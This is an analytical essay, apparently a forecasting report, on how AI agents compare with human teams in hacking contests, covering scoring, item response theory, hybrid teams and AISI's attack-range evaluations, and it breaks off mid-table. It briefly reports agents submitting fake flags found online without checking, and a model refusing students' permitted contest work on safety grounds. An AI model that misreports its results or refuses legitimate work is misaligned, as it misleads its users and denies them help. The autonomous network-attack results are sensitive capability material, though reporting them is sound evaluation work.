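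Running more copies of an AI agent costs money, so a ranking by time is partly a ranking by budget. According to Include Security, the winners of BSidesSF in 2026 ran several different models on each problem and used another model to pass useful discoveries between them. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026), Michael Debono of the security company OtterSec complains that a jeopardy leaderboard increasingly measures how much AI a team can afford to run. Time can also decide how AI agents rank against each other. At AI vs Humans, CAI won the $750 prize for the best AI team because it captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team did, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues.

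Speed matters in real hacking, since an attacker may be racing to use a flaw before the system's owner fixes it. But a ranking by speed can't show whether machines can solve harder problems than people can.

Organisers can reduce the effect of speed by making the hardest problems worth more. Suppose a human team solves one problem that no agent can solve, but misses 12 easy ones worth 50 points each. If the hard problem is worth 500 points, the team finishes 100 points behind an agent that solved all the easy ones. If it is worth 1,000, the team finishes 400 points ahead. KalmarCTF and LakeCTF have adopted steeper scoring like this. Debono considers it a stopgap, because it stops working once a new model can solve the hardest problems too.

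He would rather score teams against one another. In June 2026 he ran a problem in which teams worked out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then wrote programs that beat the other teams' players. A contest like this has no maximum score, so the best teams can't all tie. He thinks it measured the teams' efforts well, but he doesn't know how to do the same for cryptography or attacks on websites. Scoring teams this way also makes a forecaster's other difficulty worse, because the score depends completely on who else is playing.

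### Problems that change every year

An agent can improve a lot while its score falls. Suppose it solves 20 of a contest's 40 problems one year and could solve 30 of them by the next. The organisers notice what AI can do and replace 12 of those 30 with problems the agent can't solve, so its score drops from 20 to 18.

Even without such deliberate changes, years are hard to compare. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* gives yearly figures for the company's annual contest. About 80% of the fall in the median solution time between 2024 and 2026 came by 2025, but almost all of the rise in the number of teams that solved everything came in 2026. The problems also changed, so neither measure shows which year brought the bigger improvement.

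Contest organisers now also have to guess what the next model will be able to do. Debono describes spending months on a new problem, which a model released the day before the contest then solved at the first attempt. Players from the leading team Organizers told Include Security that AI struggles most with problems that involve guesswork and have few published examples. It also struggles with poorly documented software, particularly where the documentation contradicts the code. A player who competed with another top team, TheHackersCrew, objects in *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) that problems written to defeat AI are often unpleasant for people too.

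CloudLabs UFSCar's agents failed to solve a radio problem at the DEF CON qualifier. That result could mislead a forecaster, whatever the organisers intended, because an agent that fails at this problem may still be good at analysing radio signals. The problem was described as a classroom system for collecting quiz answers, so the team looked for students and answers in the signal. The signal contained only a short message that players could read after discarding most of the characters.

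People and machines in a single contest face the same problems, but their relative places still depend on which problems the organisers choose, because a change in the problems can affect one group more than the other. Tang and colleagues found that about 92% of their agents solved one logic problem that only 44% of the human teams solved, and that agents were also ahead on a cryptography problem, by 75% to 51%. People did better at reverse engineering. Organisers who replace some cryptography with reverse engineering will therefore push agents down the ranking, even if human teams find the new contest no harder than the old one.

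### Human teams that use AI

A machine that is 300 Elo points behind the best human teams has an expected score of 15% against them. If it gains 300 points in a year and the teams don't use AI, its expected score rises to 50%. If the teams use the same new models and also gain 300 points, it stays at 15%, and a forecaster who looks only at the ranking would see no progress.

The picoCTF data suggest that many people have made this change. In a typical earlier year, 20–26% of active first-time players solved at least one hard problem, and in 2026 nearly half did. Kearns and colleagues could not see which tools players used, so they infer the role of AI by ruling out other explanations. They judge that the problems had not become easier. Leaked answers usually produce a late burst of solutions among weaker teams, but in 2026 the fast solutions appeared from the start and among the top teams.

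Their argument against greater talent as the explanation is less convincing. They would expect more talent to raise everyone's results, yet 84% of returning players improved their percentile before AI tools were widely available and only 41% did after 2023. Because percentiles are relative, a wave of talented newcomers would also push returning players down. The sudden fall in times is better evidence, since talent alone is unlikely to have cut the median time to the first solution from 40 minutes to 5 in one year. Some players also told the organisers that their agents had found fake flags on outside websites and submitted them without checking.

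One remedy is to keep some contests free of AI. In 2026 the final of LakeCTF, at the Swiss university EPFL, banned language models completely. Ten teams with 80 players in total spent eight hours on about 20 problems. The top two teams scored 1,843 and 1,829 points, the third 1,295 and the last 657 (EPFL, 2026). This scoreboard clearly separates most of the teams, unlike the top of picoCTF's.

Several players said they enjoyed the contest more without AI, and one of the organisers, Luca Di Bartolomeo, said the ban let everyone see the differences in skill and preparation. Some of the gaps in score may come from LakeCTF's steep scoring, though, and the problems included playing arcade games and fishing a plastic duck out of a paddling pool with string. More importantly for a forecast, no machine attempted the same problems, so there are no machine results to compare with LakeCTF's unaided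 human results, which other contests now lack.

This would be much harder to do online. RITSEC CTF banned AI solving in 2026 as well, and its organisers disqualified more than 100 of about 800 teams, including 28 of the 36 that ranked in the world's top 50. They looked closely only at the top of the scoreboard, so they probably missed many others. A contest that merely asks people not to use AI therefore can't provide a reliable human baseline.

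### Putting different contests on one scale

Exam designers have a similar problem when they want to compare students who sat different papers. They use item response theory, which estimates each person's skill and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the chance of solving a problem is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(skill − difficulty)))

An entrant whose skill equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. With one unit more skill the chance is 73%, and with two units more it is 88%. This is the Elo formula with a problem in the opponent's place, and one unit equals about 174 Elo points. To work backwards from the share p of problems that an entrant solved, the formula becomes:

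skill − difficulty = ln(p / (1 − p))

In an invented example, an agent and human team A enter an open contest with 40 problems. The same agent later competes against human team B in an elite final with 22 problems. Neither team uses AI, and for simplicity all the problems within each contest are equally hard.

| Entrant | Open contest | Elite final | Estimated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 20 of 40 | Did not enter | 0 |
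| Agent | 29 of 40 | 6 of 22 | 1 |
| Team B | Did not enter | 16 of 22 | 3 |

The scale can start anywhere, so we can set the difficulty of the open contest to 0. Team A solved half the problems, which gives it a skill of 0. The agent solved 72.5%, which gives it a skill of ln(0.725/0.275), or about 1. In the final, the agent solved only 27%, and ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1. Its skill is still 1, so the final's problems must have a difficulty of 2. Team B solved 73% of them, which puts its skill one unit above their difficulty, at 3.

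A single skill estimate for the agent fits both its first place in one contest and its last place in the other. The model also compares teams A and B, which never met. It predicts that team B would solve about 95% of the open contest's problems and that team A would solve about 12% of the final's. These estimates are rough because there were so few problems. Even if the model is exactly right, the gap of 3 units between the two teams has a standard error of about 0.8.

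### The data that such a scale needs

The calculation works only because the same version of the agent entered both contests. Suppose a newer version enters the next year's final and solves half the problems. The agent may have improved by one unit, or the new problems may be one unit easier. Organisers could find out which by giving the new version some of the open contest's old problems. If it now solves 88% of them, its skill has risen from 1 to 2, and the new final is as hard as the previous one.

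The old problems would have to stay secret, but CTF players like to publish their solutions, and organisers often publish the problems too. Contests can also disappear. PlaidCTF, where Claude solved nothing in April 2025, is no longer running, according to *The CTF scene is dead*, so nobody can enter a newer model in it.

A useful scale also needs people known to be working without AI. The university contest that Tang and colleagues studied did not meet this condition, because they gave the students an assistant that ran the same models as the agents. The best agent came second, but the human teams it competed against had some AI help.

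That study is a better example of how to record cost and time. The best agent ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. It scored 4,900 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 1,100 with the older Haiku 3.5, so an agent's score depends heavily on its model. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) recommends that contests log the use of AI and create separate tracks for it. Hack The Box already labels agent accounts.

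A single number may be too simple a measure of skill, even with all these data. On the scale above, the agents in Tang's study were ahead of the human teams by about 1 unit on the cryptography problem and 2.6 units on the logic problem, but behind them in reverse engineering. Separate scales for each kind of problem would handle this better, but they would need many more problems than the two to five of each kind in that contest.

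Researchers already use item response theory to compare AI models. The capability index of Epoch AI, a research group, is one example, but *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out that it uses whole benchmarks rather than individual problems. A contest could provide data on individual problems with little extra effort. LakeCTF's organisers would have most of the data an item response model needs if an agent attempted the problems on the day of the final and they recorded its AI model, time and spending, and kept a few problems secret for the next year.

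### Whether the contests still measure skill

*The CTF scene is dead*, published in May 2026, argues that open online contests no longer measure human skill. Its author found that GPT-5.5 and its Pro version could solve some of the hardest problems on Hack The Box from a single prompt. Some players compare AI with chess engines, which did not kill chess. The author replies that chess players may not use engines during a game, while most CTF teams can use AI as much as they like.

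Defenders of the contests usually point to the elite finals. Include Security reported in spring 2026 that AI still could not solve most problems on its own at DEF CON or hxp, another very hard contest. Problems that few teams solve are worth more points, so the ones AI could not solve still decided who won. But AI had apparently solved hxp's cryptography problems without help in December 2025, so it was catching up even there.

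*The CTF scene is dead* accepts that AI can't solve everything in these finals, but argues that they are a poor defence of CTFs in general. Few people play in a final, and teams reach it through a qualifier with easier problems. If agents can solve the qualifier, some of the people best able to compete in the final may never get there.

The top three teams in the DEF CON final in August 2026 scored 578,103, 454,797 and 425,686, so the final could still separate the best teams from one another. These scores don't show that people are better than machines, because no autonomous entrant has a known result there and the teams may have relied heavily on AI. The Codegate final is much better evidence that people are still better, because an agent took part and 유 reports the assessment that it still fell short of human strategy and judgement on complex problems. But that evidence comes from one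 agent, running an unknown model, in July.

None of these accounts covers GPT-6 or GPT-6.2 Astra. These models' success on the cyber range that Kovacs describes makes July's result a weak guide to how agents would perform in December. In the invented example, an agent that gained two units of skill would go from solving 6 problems in the final to solving 16, tying team B. The defenders were probably right about the agents of mid-2026, but nobody has tested whether they are still right.

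Most open contests have become a poor way to rank people, as critics argue, but they are still useful for forecasting machines. At BSidesSF in 2025, AI could solve the easy problems but not the most valuable ones, and only the winning team came close to solving everything. A year later, agents could solve almost all the problems. Comparing the two years shows how quickly machines improved on problems of that level. But only the hardest finals are still difficult enough to show machines overtaking people, and most of them take place just once a year, with perhaps a dozen or two teams.

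## Teams that combine people and machines

Many of the strongest teams in hacking contests now use AI agents. Hybrid teams of people and machines have a longer history in chess, which suggests a way to forecast the crossover. In chess, machines first helped weak players, then strong ones as the machines improved, until people could no longer improve the machines' play. If hacking follows the same sequence, how much people still add to a machine's performance should indicate how near the crossover is.

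This signal is easy to misread, as some invented Elo ratings show:

| Stage | People alone | Machine alone | Hybrid team | Machine adds | People add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine well behind | 2800 | 2600 | 2850 | 50 | 250 |
| Crossover | 2800 | 2800 | 2950 | 150 | 150 |
| Machine ahead | 2800 | 3100 | 3150 | 350 | 50 |
| People no longer help | 2800 | 3400 | 3400 | 600 | 0 |

The machine's contribution is the team's rating minus the people's rating, and the people's contribution is the team's rating minus the machine's. The crossover comes when the two contributions are equal. At that point the team still rates 150 points higher than the machine alone, and people stop helping only much later. A forecaster who waits until people stop helping will therefore date the crossover too late, and evidence that people still help doesn't show that the crossover lies ahead. Placing a contest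 in this table requires results for people alone, the machine alone, and the two together on the same problems.

### Advanced chess and freestyle chess

In June 1998, about a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format called "advanced chess". Each player had an hour for all his moves and a PC with the chess program Fritz 5 and databases of openings and endgames. The match ended 3–3, and Kasparov won the tie-break. He recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, and that the computers cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

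This fits the idea that a machine helps the weaker player more, but six games are not many. If Kasparov had a 75% chance of winning each game and draws were impossible, he would still win three or fewer out of six about 17% of the time. The Independent called the match an "utterly futile exercise" and thought the only decent chess came in the five-minute playoff, when neither player had time to use his laptop.

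León hosted advanced chess every June until 2002, and Maastricht held similar matches from 2004 to 2006, according to Chess for All Ages' *Chess of the Future -or- Chess of the Past?* (2010). Both players used a computer in these matches and no computer played alone, so the results couldn't show whether a person made a computer stronger.

Freestyle chess tournaments were open to people, computers and any mixture of the two. The first took place in 2005 on the online server Playchess. Two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors and special chess hardware, failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). When four entrants remained, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet.

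Four days later, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs had won, beating teams of strong grandmasters with the help of three computers. The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, had US ratings of 1685 and 1398. Playing alone, even Cramton would have an expected score of less than 1% against a grandmaster rated 2500.

Stephen and Cramton did not add superior chess skill to their computers. *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* lists Stephen's education as a master's degree in statistics and his job as database administration. Kasparov credited the pair's skill at directing their computers, and concluded that a weak player with a good method could beat a strong player with a worse one. That seems plausible, though it is hard to separate their method from the advantage of three computers. Kasparov's conclusion also complicates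 the hypothesis, because the people who add most to a machine may not be the best in the field.

Two years later, a machine playing on its own did much better. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (ChessBase, 2007) reports that a 32-processor computer called Mission Control came first among 112 participants in the qualifying event of the sixth freestyle tournament in June 2007. A week later, it came sixth out of ten in the final. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an international master, won the final. Rajlich wrote Rybka, the program that had passed the highest human rating the year before, so his team may have had better software. The two events suggest that a machine alone was close to the best hybrid teams by 2007, but that people probably still added something.

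### When people stopped helping chess engines

In chess, people kept contributing to teams with machines for at least ten years after Deep Blue's victory in 1997. The minimum is only one year if the count starts in 2006, when a program first passed the top human rating. A forecaster who applies this interval to hacking has to decide which event marks the point when machines overtook people.

The end of the interval is harder to date, even from correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move and may use engines. Games between its top players now nearly always end in draws. That would happen if people added nothing to their engines, but also if they still found slightly better moves and the other side's engine was good enough to hold the draw. As at picoCTF in 2026, the results can no longer show a small difference in skill.

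Chess supports the general sequence but does not show exactly how long the last stage lasts. It does show that hybrid teams can keep winning for years after machines have surpassed people.

### Hybrid hacking teams before language models

At the 2016 DEF CON hacking final, where Mayhem played without human help, team Shellphish brought its own system, Mechanical Phish, to help its human players. Mechanical Phish had come third in the all-machine contest. The final scores cannot show how much it helped, because Shellphish did not also play without it.

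A year later, some of the same researchers tested a different division of labour. In *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), Shoshitaishvili and colleagues built a version of Mechanical Phish that ran the search for flaws itself and gave people small, well-defined tasks where progress depended on understanding what a program was for, which the automated methods of the time could not work out. Even people with no expertise in hacking significantly improved its results. Non-experts had also helped machines in the 2005 chess tournament, but here the machine assigned the tasks.

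In China's Zongheng Cup in 2021, an automated system supported two people in a three-against-three contest. A laboratory under the Chinese military's equipment department ran the event, and Cary notes that DARPA was pursuing the same idea in its programme Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security. The format suggests that military planners in both countries thought people still had a lot to add. Cary reports no separate scores for the people and the machine, so it is unclear how much the people added.

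### From giving advice to running the tools

PentestGPT, a system from 2023, used a language model to plan an attack and suggest commands, but a person had to type them and check the results. With this help, it came 24th of 248 teams in a CTF. Its successor CAI, which came sixth in the Dragos contest, ran the tools itself. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change from AI-guided humans to human-guided AI, in which people supervise instead of doing the work.

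The comparison of CAI with human experts on 54 problems is less useful than it looks. CAI was 11 times faster overall, but slower than people at cryptography and at exploiting compiled programs. Oddly, people took almost ten days in total on the "very easy" problems and only about three hours on the "insane" ones. The categories may contain different numbers of problems, but people were probably not working for much of those ten days.

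In the paper's final stage, "human-guided AI", the guidance came from an algorithm that calculated good strategies for attackers and defenders. In 44 trials on simulated networks, the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 43% when it received this advice. The trials show that an agent can benefit from guidance, but not that it needs a person to provide it.

By August 2025, language models had begun to help some of the world's best hackers at the hardest contests, but only on a few problems. At that month's DEF CON final, they gave players major help with two problems but were not particularly useful for the rest, according to Include Security. A language model did almost all the work on one problem from that final, called "ico".

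### NeuroGrid, November 2025

The largest comparison of people with and without AI comes from NeuroGrid, the jeopardy contest that Hack The Box ran over 72 hours in November 2025. Hybrid teams and human-only teams attempted the same 36 problems in separate rankings. The analysis covers 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one problem. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* found that the AI teams' advantage fell steadily towards the top of the rankings:

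| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times |

The figure of 3.2 exaggerates the difference between typical working teams. Among teams that solved at least one problem, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7. But 87 of the 120 AI teams solved something, compared with 441 of the 958 human-only teams, so including the teams that solved nothing raises the ratio to about 2.7.

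The rest of the gap probably comes from how Hack The Box averaged its data. For each problem, it calculated the ratio of the AI teams' solve rate to the human-only teams' solve rate, and then it took the mean of those ratios. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human-only teams solve an easy problem, while 6% and 1% solve a hard one. The ratios are 2 and 6, with a mean of 4, although the AI teams' combined solve rate is only 2.2 times as high. This method stops popular problems from dominating the result, as the company intended, but it gives a lot of weight to problems that hardly anyone solved.

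The decline from 3.2 to 1.69 may partly reflect the upper limit on solve rates, rather than AI helping weak teams more than strong ones. If a group already solves half the problems, AI can at most double its solve rate. On the item response scale, which measures skill by the odds of solving a problem, the strong group can even gain more. Suppose AI raises a weak group's solve rate from 5% to 16%, and a strong group's from 50% to 84.5%. The ratios are 3.2 and 1.69, as at NeuroGrid, but the weak group gains 1.3 units of skill and the strong group 1.7. A forecaster therefore needs the solve rates, not just their ratios, to tell which group benefited more.

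The elite comparison also includes few teams. If Hack The Box ranked the two groups separately, the top 5% of each consisted of six AI teams and about 48 human-only teams.

#### Why 32 of 36 and 41 of 45 can both be right

The best human-only team solved all 36 problems, while the best AI team solved 32. According to *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), an account by the developer who came fifth, the 36 problems contained 45 flags, five of them in one forensics problem. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count flags rather than problems when they report that CAI won the AI ranking with 41 of 45.

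CAI missed four flags. If they belonged to four different problems, it completed 32 problems in full, the same number that Hack The Box gives for the best AI team. The two sources almost certainly describe the same result. CAI captured 91% of the flags, enough to beat the other AI teams but not the best people.

Three problems were not solved by any AI team. Two required players to exploit compiled programs, and the third involved blockchain software. Hack The Box had rated one of the three only medium in difficulty. The top human team solved all three, according to 0ca.

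The human victory is weaker evidence than it seems that teams do better without AI, because eight times as many human-only teams took part. If AI had made no difference, there would still have been an 89% chance that the best of the 1,078 teams was human-only. A ban on AI is also hard to enforce online, as RITSEC's organisers found. But if the top team really worked without AI, its result is strong evidence that the best people could still beat the best available agents on these problems in November 2025.

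#### Speed and supervision

Among the top 5% of teams, the AI teams' clearest advantage was speed. They were about four times as fast as human-only teams, measured by median time to solve each problem. Accounts disagree about the wider field. Hack The Box's briefing puts AI teams 43% ahead across all teams that solved a problem, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average. SecurityBrief US adds that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. The large speed gain at the top therefore seems to require either a better agent or a person who notices when an agent is wasting time.

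The AI teams' results do not show what the machines could do alone. 0ca says he solved nothing by hand, but he launched the agents, monitored them and encouraged them to try something else when they gave up. His progress came in several steps:

| Set-up | Further problems solved |
|---|---|
| His own agent with a free Grok model | 8 |
| The same agent with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 |
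| More interactive work with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 |
| Claude Code | 3, one of them incomplete |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 | 4 |

He solved 18 problems with his automated agent and 12 more after becoming more involved and changing tools. GPT-5.1 may have solved four of those 12 without his help, so they shouldn't all be credited to human help. But he also chose which models to use and when to switch, and he thinks he lost time by being too cautious with money.

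This account also weakens the claim that CAI's design is superior. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute CAI's success to its architecture, pointing out that it scored 10,517 points in 64 minutes, while 0ca needed more than 24 hours. But 0ca started with a free model and did not try Codex until the last day, so some of CAI's lead was due to his budget and strategy.

### Strong teams were quicker to adopt agents

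By 2026, AI agents were common among the top teams in Hack The Box's annual contest for companies. Hack The Box counted 93 agent accounts across 54 teams. Those 54 teams included 17 of the top 25 (68%) but only 16 of the next 75 (21%).

Strong teams may have been more likely to use agents, so the agents may not explain why those 17 teams were at the top. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 strong teams would each solve 30 problems without AI, and 90 weak teams would each solve 10. An agent adds two problems to any team's total, and eight strong teams and nine weak ones use agents. The teams with agents then solve 21.4 problems on average, and those without solve 10.5. The difference is almost 11 problems, but only two of them are due to the agents.

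Hack The Box acknowledges that its data do not show cause and effect. Help Net Security makes the same point, noting that the teams that brought agents were the ones that least needed help. Agent accounts earned 4.6% of all points in the contest, though only 46 of the 93 were active and players may also have used AI through their own accounts. Agents submitted 4.2% of the flags, so the average agent flag was worth about 10% more than the contest average, which suggests that agents were not confined to easy problems.

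The selection problem also affects NeuroGrid. A team that enters an AI contest with a $50,000 prize has probably spent time building an agent, while many of the human-only teams may have joined out of curiosity. This difference in commitment could explain some of the gap between 27% and 16%.

Student contests provide better evidence that AI has helped weak players, because the change was large and affected almost everyone. Kearns and colleagues report that half of all US middle and high school teams in picoCTF solved at least one hard problem in 2026, up from about one in five the year before. A few talented teams choosing to use agents would not easily explain such a jump.

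Debono thinks that strong players have gained less. From experience rather than measurement, he sketches a curve of results that is now nearly flat from weak players to good ones and rises sharply only for the very best. The curve fits the picoCTF data, but not the popularity of agents among Hack The Box's leading teams, who would have little reason to pay for agents that did not help them. The two could be reconciled if agents save elite teams time on the easier problems, leaving people free to work on the few that decide the contest.

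Random assignment would separate the effect of AI from the choice to use it. An organiser could give agents to a randomly chosen half of the teams that want them and compare the two halves, or have the same teams play comparable sets of problems with and without them.

### When people hold an agent back

At the university contest that Tang and colleagues studied, 41 of the 95 players joined the study and used its AI assistant. The best autonomous agent, which would have come second, cost $96.32 to run.

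Most human teams did worse with AI help than the best agent did alone. Tang and colleagues examined 2,299 messages between players and the assistant and concluded that the players often limited their teams' performance. Players left out information the model needed or wrote vague requests. As time ran short, many stopped working through problems with the assistant and handed it whole tasks. Weaker players sometimes repeated a request, hoping for a better answer. Some players also complained that the model refused to help for safety reasons, a problem that affected the agents less.

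In the table of invented ratings, people never make a team worse, but here they apparently did for most teams. The set-up may explain part of the difference, because an agent could run tools and act on the results at once, while the players mainly worked through a chat. The best agent was also the best of 12 combinations of agent and model, and a team that had picked one in advance would probably have done worse.

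The contest's results also partly resembled those of freestyle chess. Players with little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI experience scored competitively, while players with moderate hacking knowledge who were new to AI solved few problems. The best players, though, generally had both hacking knowledge and AI experience. These groups were small, and the players rated their own expertise.

CSAW, an annual student security event, made a similar comparison in 2025. Its teams could steer a model themselves, let an agent work by itself, or combine the two. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, found that autonomous and combined approaches completed more of the problems that required repeated testing and tool use. This is consistent with people slowing the machine down, since each attempt takes longer when a person has to approve or copy every command.

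But the teams chose their own approach. The organisers gave up to 25% extra credit for autonomous or customised agents, even to teams that solved nothing with them, which probably attracted people who already knew how to build one. CSAW did avoid another common problem by requiring conversation logs or a record of each agent's actions, which let organisers check how much a person had done. Teams received no points for a correct flag that appeared without any work leading to it.

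### Where hacking stands on the chess sequence

Hacking's place on the chess sequence depends on how difficult the contest is. By spring 2026, people had little left to add in student contests and the easier open ones. Agents solved almost everything at BSidesSF, and only one team of people with AI beat the best agent at Tang's university contest. People still mattered in the elite contests. In the Codegate final in July 2026, KAIST's agent, working alone, finished behind 17 teams, some of which used AI.

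That result shows that the best hybrid teams were stronger than one particular machine, but not that people alone were stronger than it. A hybrid team finished ahead of a machine in the 2007 freestyle chess final, when chess programs had already passed the best people. Codegate's result is compatible with machines having passed the best people at hacking too, but KAIST's agent finished so low that this seems unlikely.

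NeuroGrid is better evidence about people without AI. Its top human-only team beat every AI team, including those whose agents had human supervisors, so hacking had not reached the crossover as of November 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then. The strongest ones 0ca used, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, are all well behind GPT-6.2 Astra. No contest since has published results for elite people alone, a current agent alone and the two together, and most contests no longer have players who are known to work without AI.

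The last stage of the sequence could also take longer in hacking than in chess. A chess team has to agree on each move, so a much weaker partner is usually no help, but partners in a jeopardy contest can work on different problems. If an agent solves 38 of 40 problems and a person solves only 10, the person still improves the team's score if the agent missed one of those 10. Hybrid teams could therefore keep winning such contests long after an agent could beat any all-human team.

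## Tests and events outside the contests

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have no known results in a contest against people, but researchers have tested both in other ways. Several older models have results from both inside and outside contests, and comparing the two is a way to check whether a good place in a contest predicted what a model could do elsewhere.

### Time horizons for hacking

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon to track progress on tasks of very different lengths. Researchers collect tasks, measure or estimate how long a skilled person needs for each, and run the model on all of them. They then fit a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a success rate of 50% or 80%. The curve uses the same item response formula, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty.

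The choice of success rate makes a big difference. In METR's results, the 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). With that ratio, the curve has a simple form:

P = H / (H + t)

Here P is the chance of success, H is the 50% horizon and t is the time a person needs. A model with a 50% horizon of three hours would succeed at 80% of 45-minute tasks and 20% of 12-hour tasks.

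*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an early estimate for hacking that combined five benchmarks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, made a later one with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) quotes the Lyptus results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed experts on more than a third of its own set of self-contained hacking tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

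| Estimate | Systems | Success rate | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov, March 2025 contest | Best AI agents entered | 50% | About 1 hour | Not estimated |
| Peters, June 2025 | Best models at the time | 50% | About 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Best models since late 2024 | 80% | Not given | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, quoted by Clark, April 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 3.1 and 3.2 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |
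| AISI, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | 80% | Too long to measure well | Unclear, but ahead of the 4.7-month trend |

The estimate from contest data is ten times Peters' estimate, though both describe systems from the first half of 2025. At Peters' doubling time, a factor of ten equals about 17 months of progress. The contest data probably overstate how long the problems take, because players' times included breaks and the median player in an open contest is slower than a professional. Peters' estimate may be too low, because he gave the models only one attempt at each task.

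A horizon also depends on how many tokens, or fragments of words, the model may use. Lyptus allowed 2 million per task. When it gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens on the tasks the model had failed, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. At Lyptus's doubling time, an increase that large would take about ten months. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

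AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare them over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon.

### An extrapolation and how it fared

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A forecaster could have used this figure to predict when a model would do equally well at tasks that take 40 hours, a full working week. That is 150 times as long as 16 minutes, or about 7.2 doublings.

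| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 months | Lowest AISI estimate when it leaves out one model | 30 months | March 2028 |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 34 months | July 2028 |
| 5.0 months | Highest AISI estimate when it leaves out one model | 36 months | September 2028 |
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 58 months | July 2030 |

AISI revised its doubling time within three months, which moved the forecast date by two years. The starting horizon matters much less. If Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 32 minutes, the date would move by one doubling, or 4.7 months at the February rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) makes the same point about software. It projects a horizon of one month of work after 4.8 years, starting from 39 minutes and doubling every 218 days. Halving the starting horizon adds 0.6 years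 to that projection, while doubling the doubling time adds 4.8 years.

Even the fastest of these hacking forecasts was soon too slow. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the 80% horizon would have been just under an hour in May 2026 and would have reached eight hours in August 2027. But in May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit.

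Six tasks are too few to establish an eight-hour horizon, and AISI timed experts on only some of them. The tasks may also suit models unusually well. But if the horizon was eight hours in April 2026, it would reach 40 hours in March 2027 at the faster rate or November 2027 at the slower one. That would make the forecast for the 40-hour milestone well over a year earlier than before.

METR had a similar problem with Mythos Preview on its own tasks, which cover mostly software. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. This means the model could do somewhere between a day's work and more than a week's work half the time. The ends of the range are 2.7 doublings apart, so forecasters who start from this estimate face that much uncertainty before they choose a growth rate.

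### The UK institute's cyber ranges

The tasks behind these horizons are self-contained, so AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether models can link many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 computers and involves a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both begin after the intruder has gained access to the network, and neither has defenders who respond or any penalty for setting off alerts.

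AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing gave roughly the same additional progress, with no sign of levelling off. None of the models finished either range, The Last Ones or Cooling Tower. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first to finish The Last Ones. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

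AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive research. The earlier ranges had a deliberately weak route for the model to find, but Zero Energy has none. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two of the three models tested had beaten it in every completed run:

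| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
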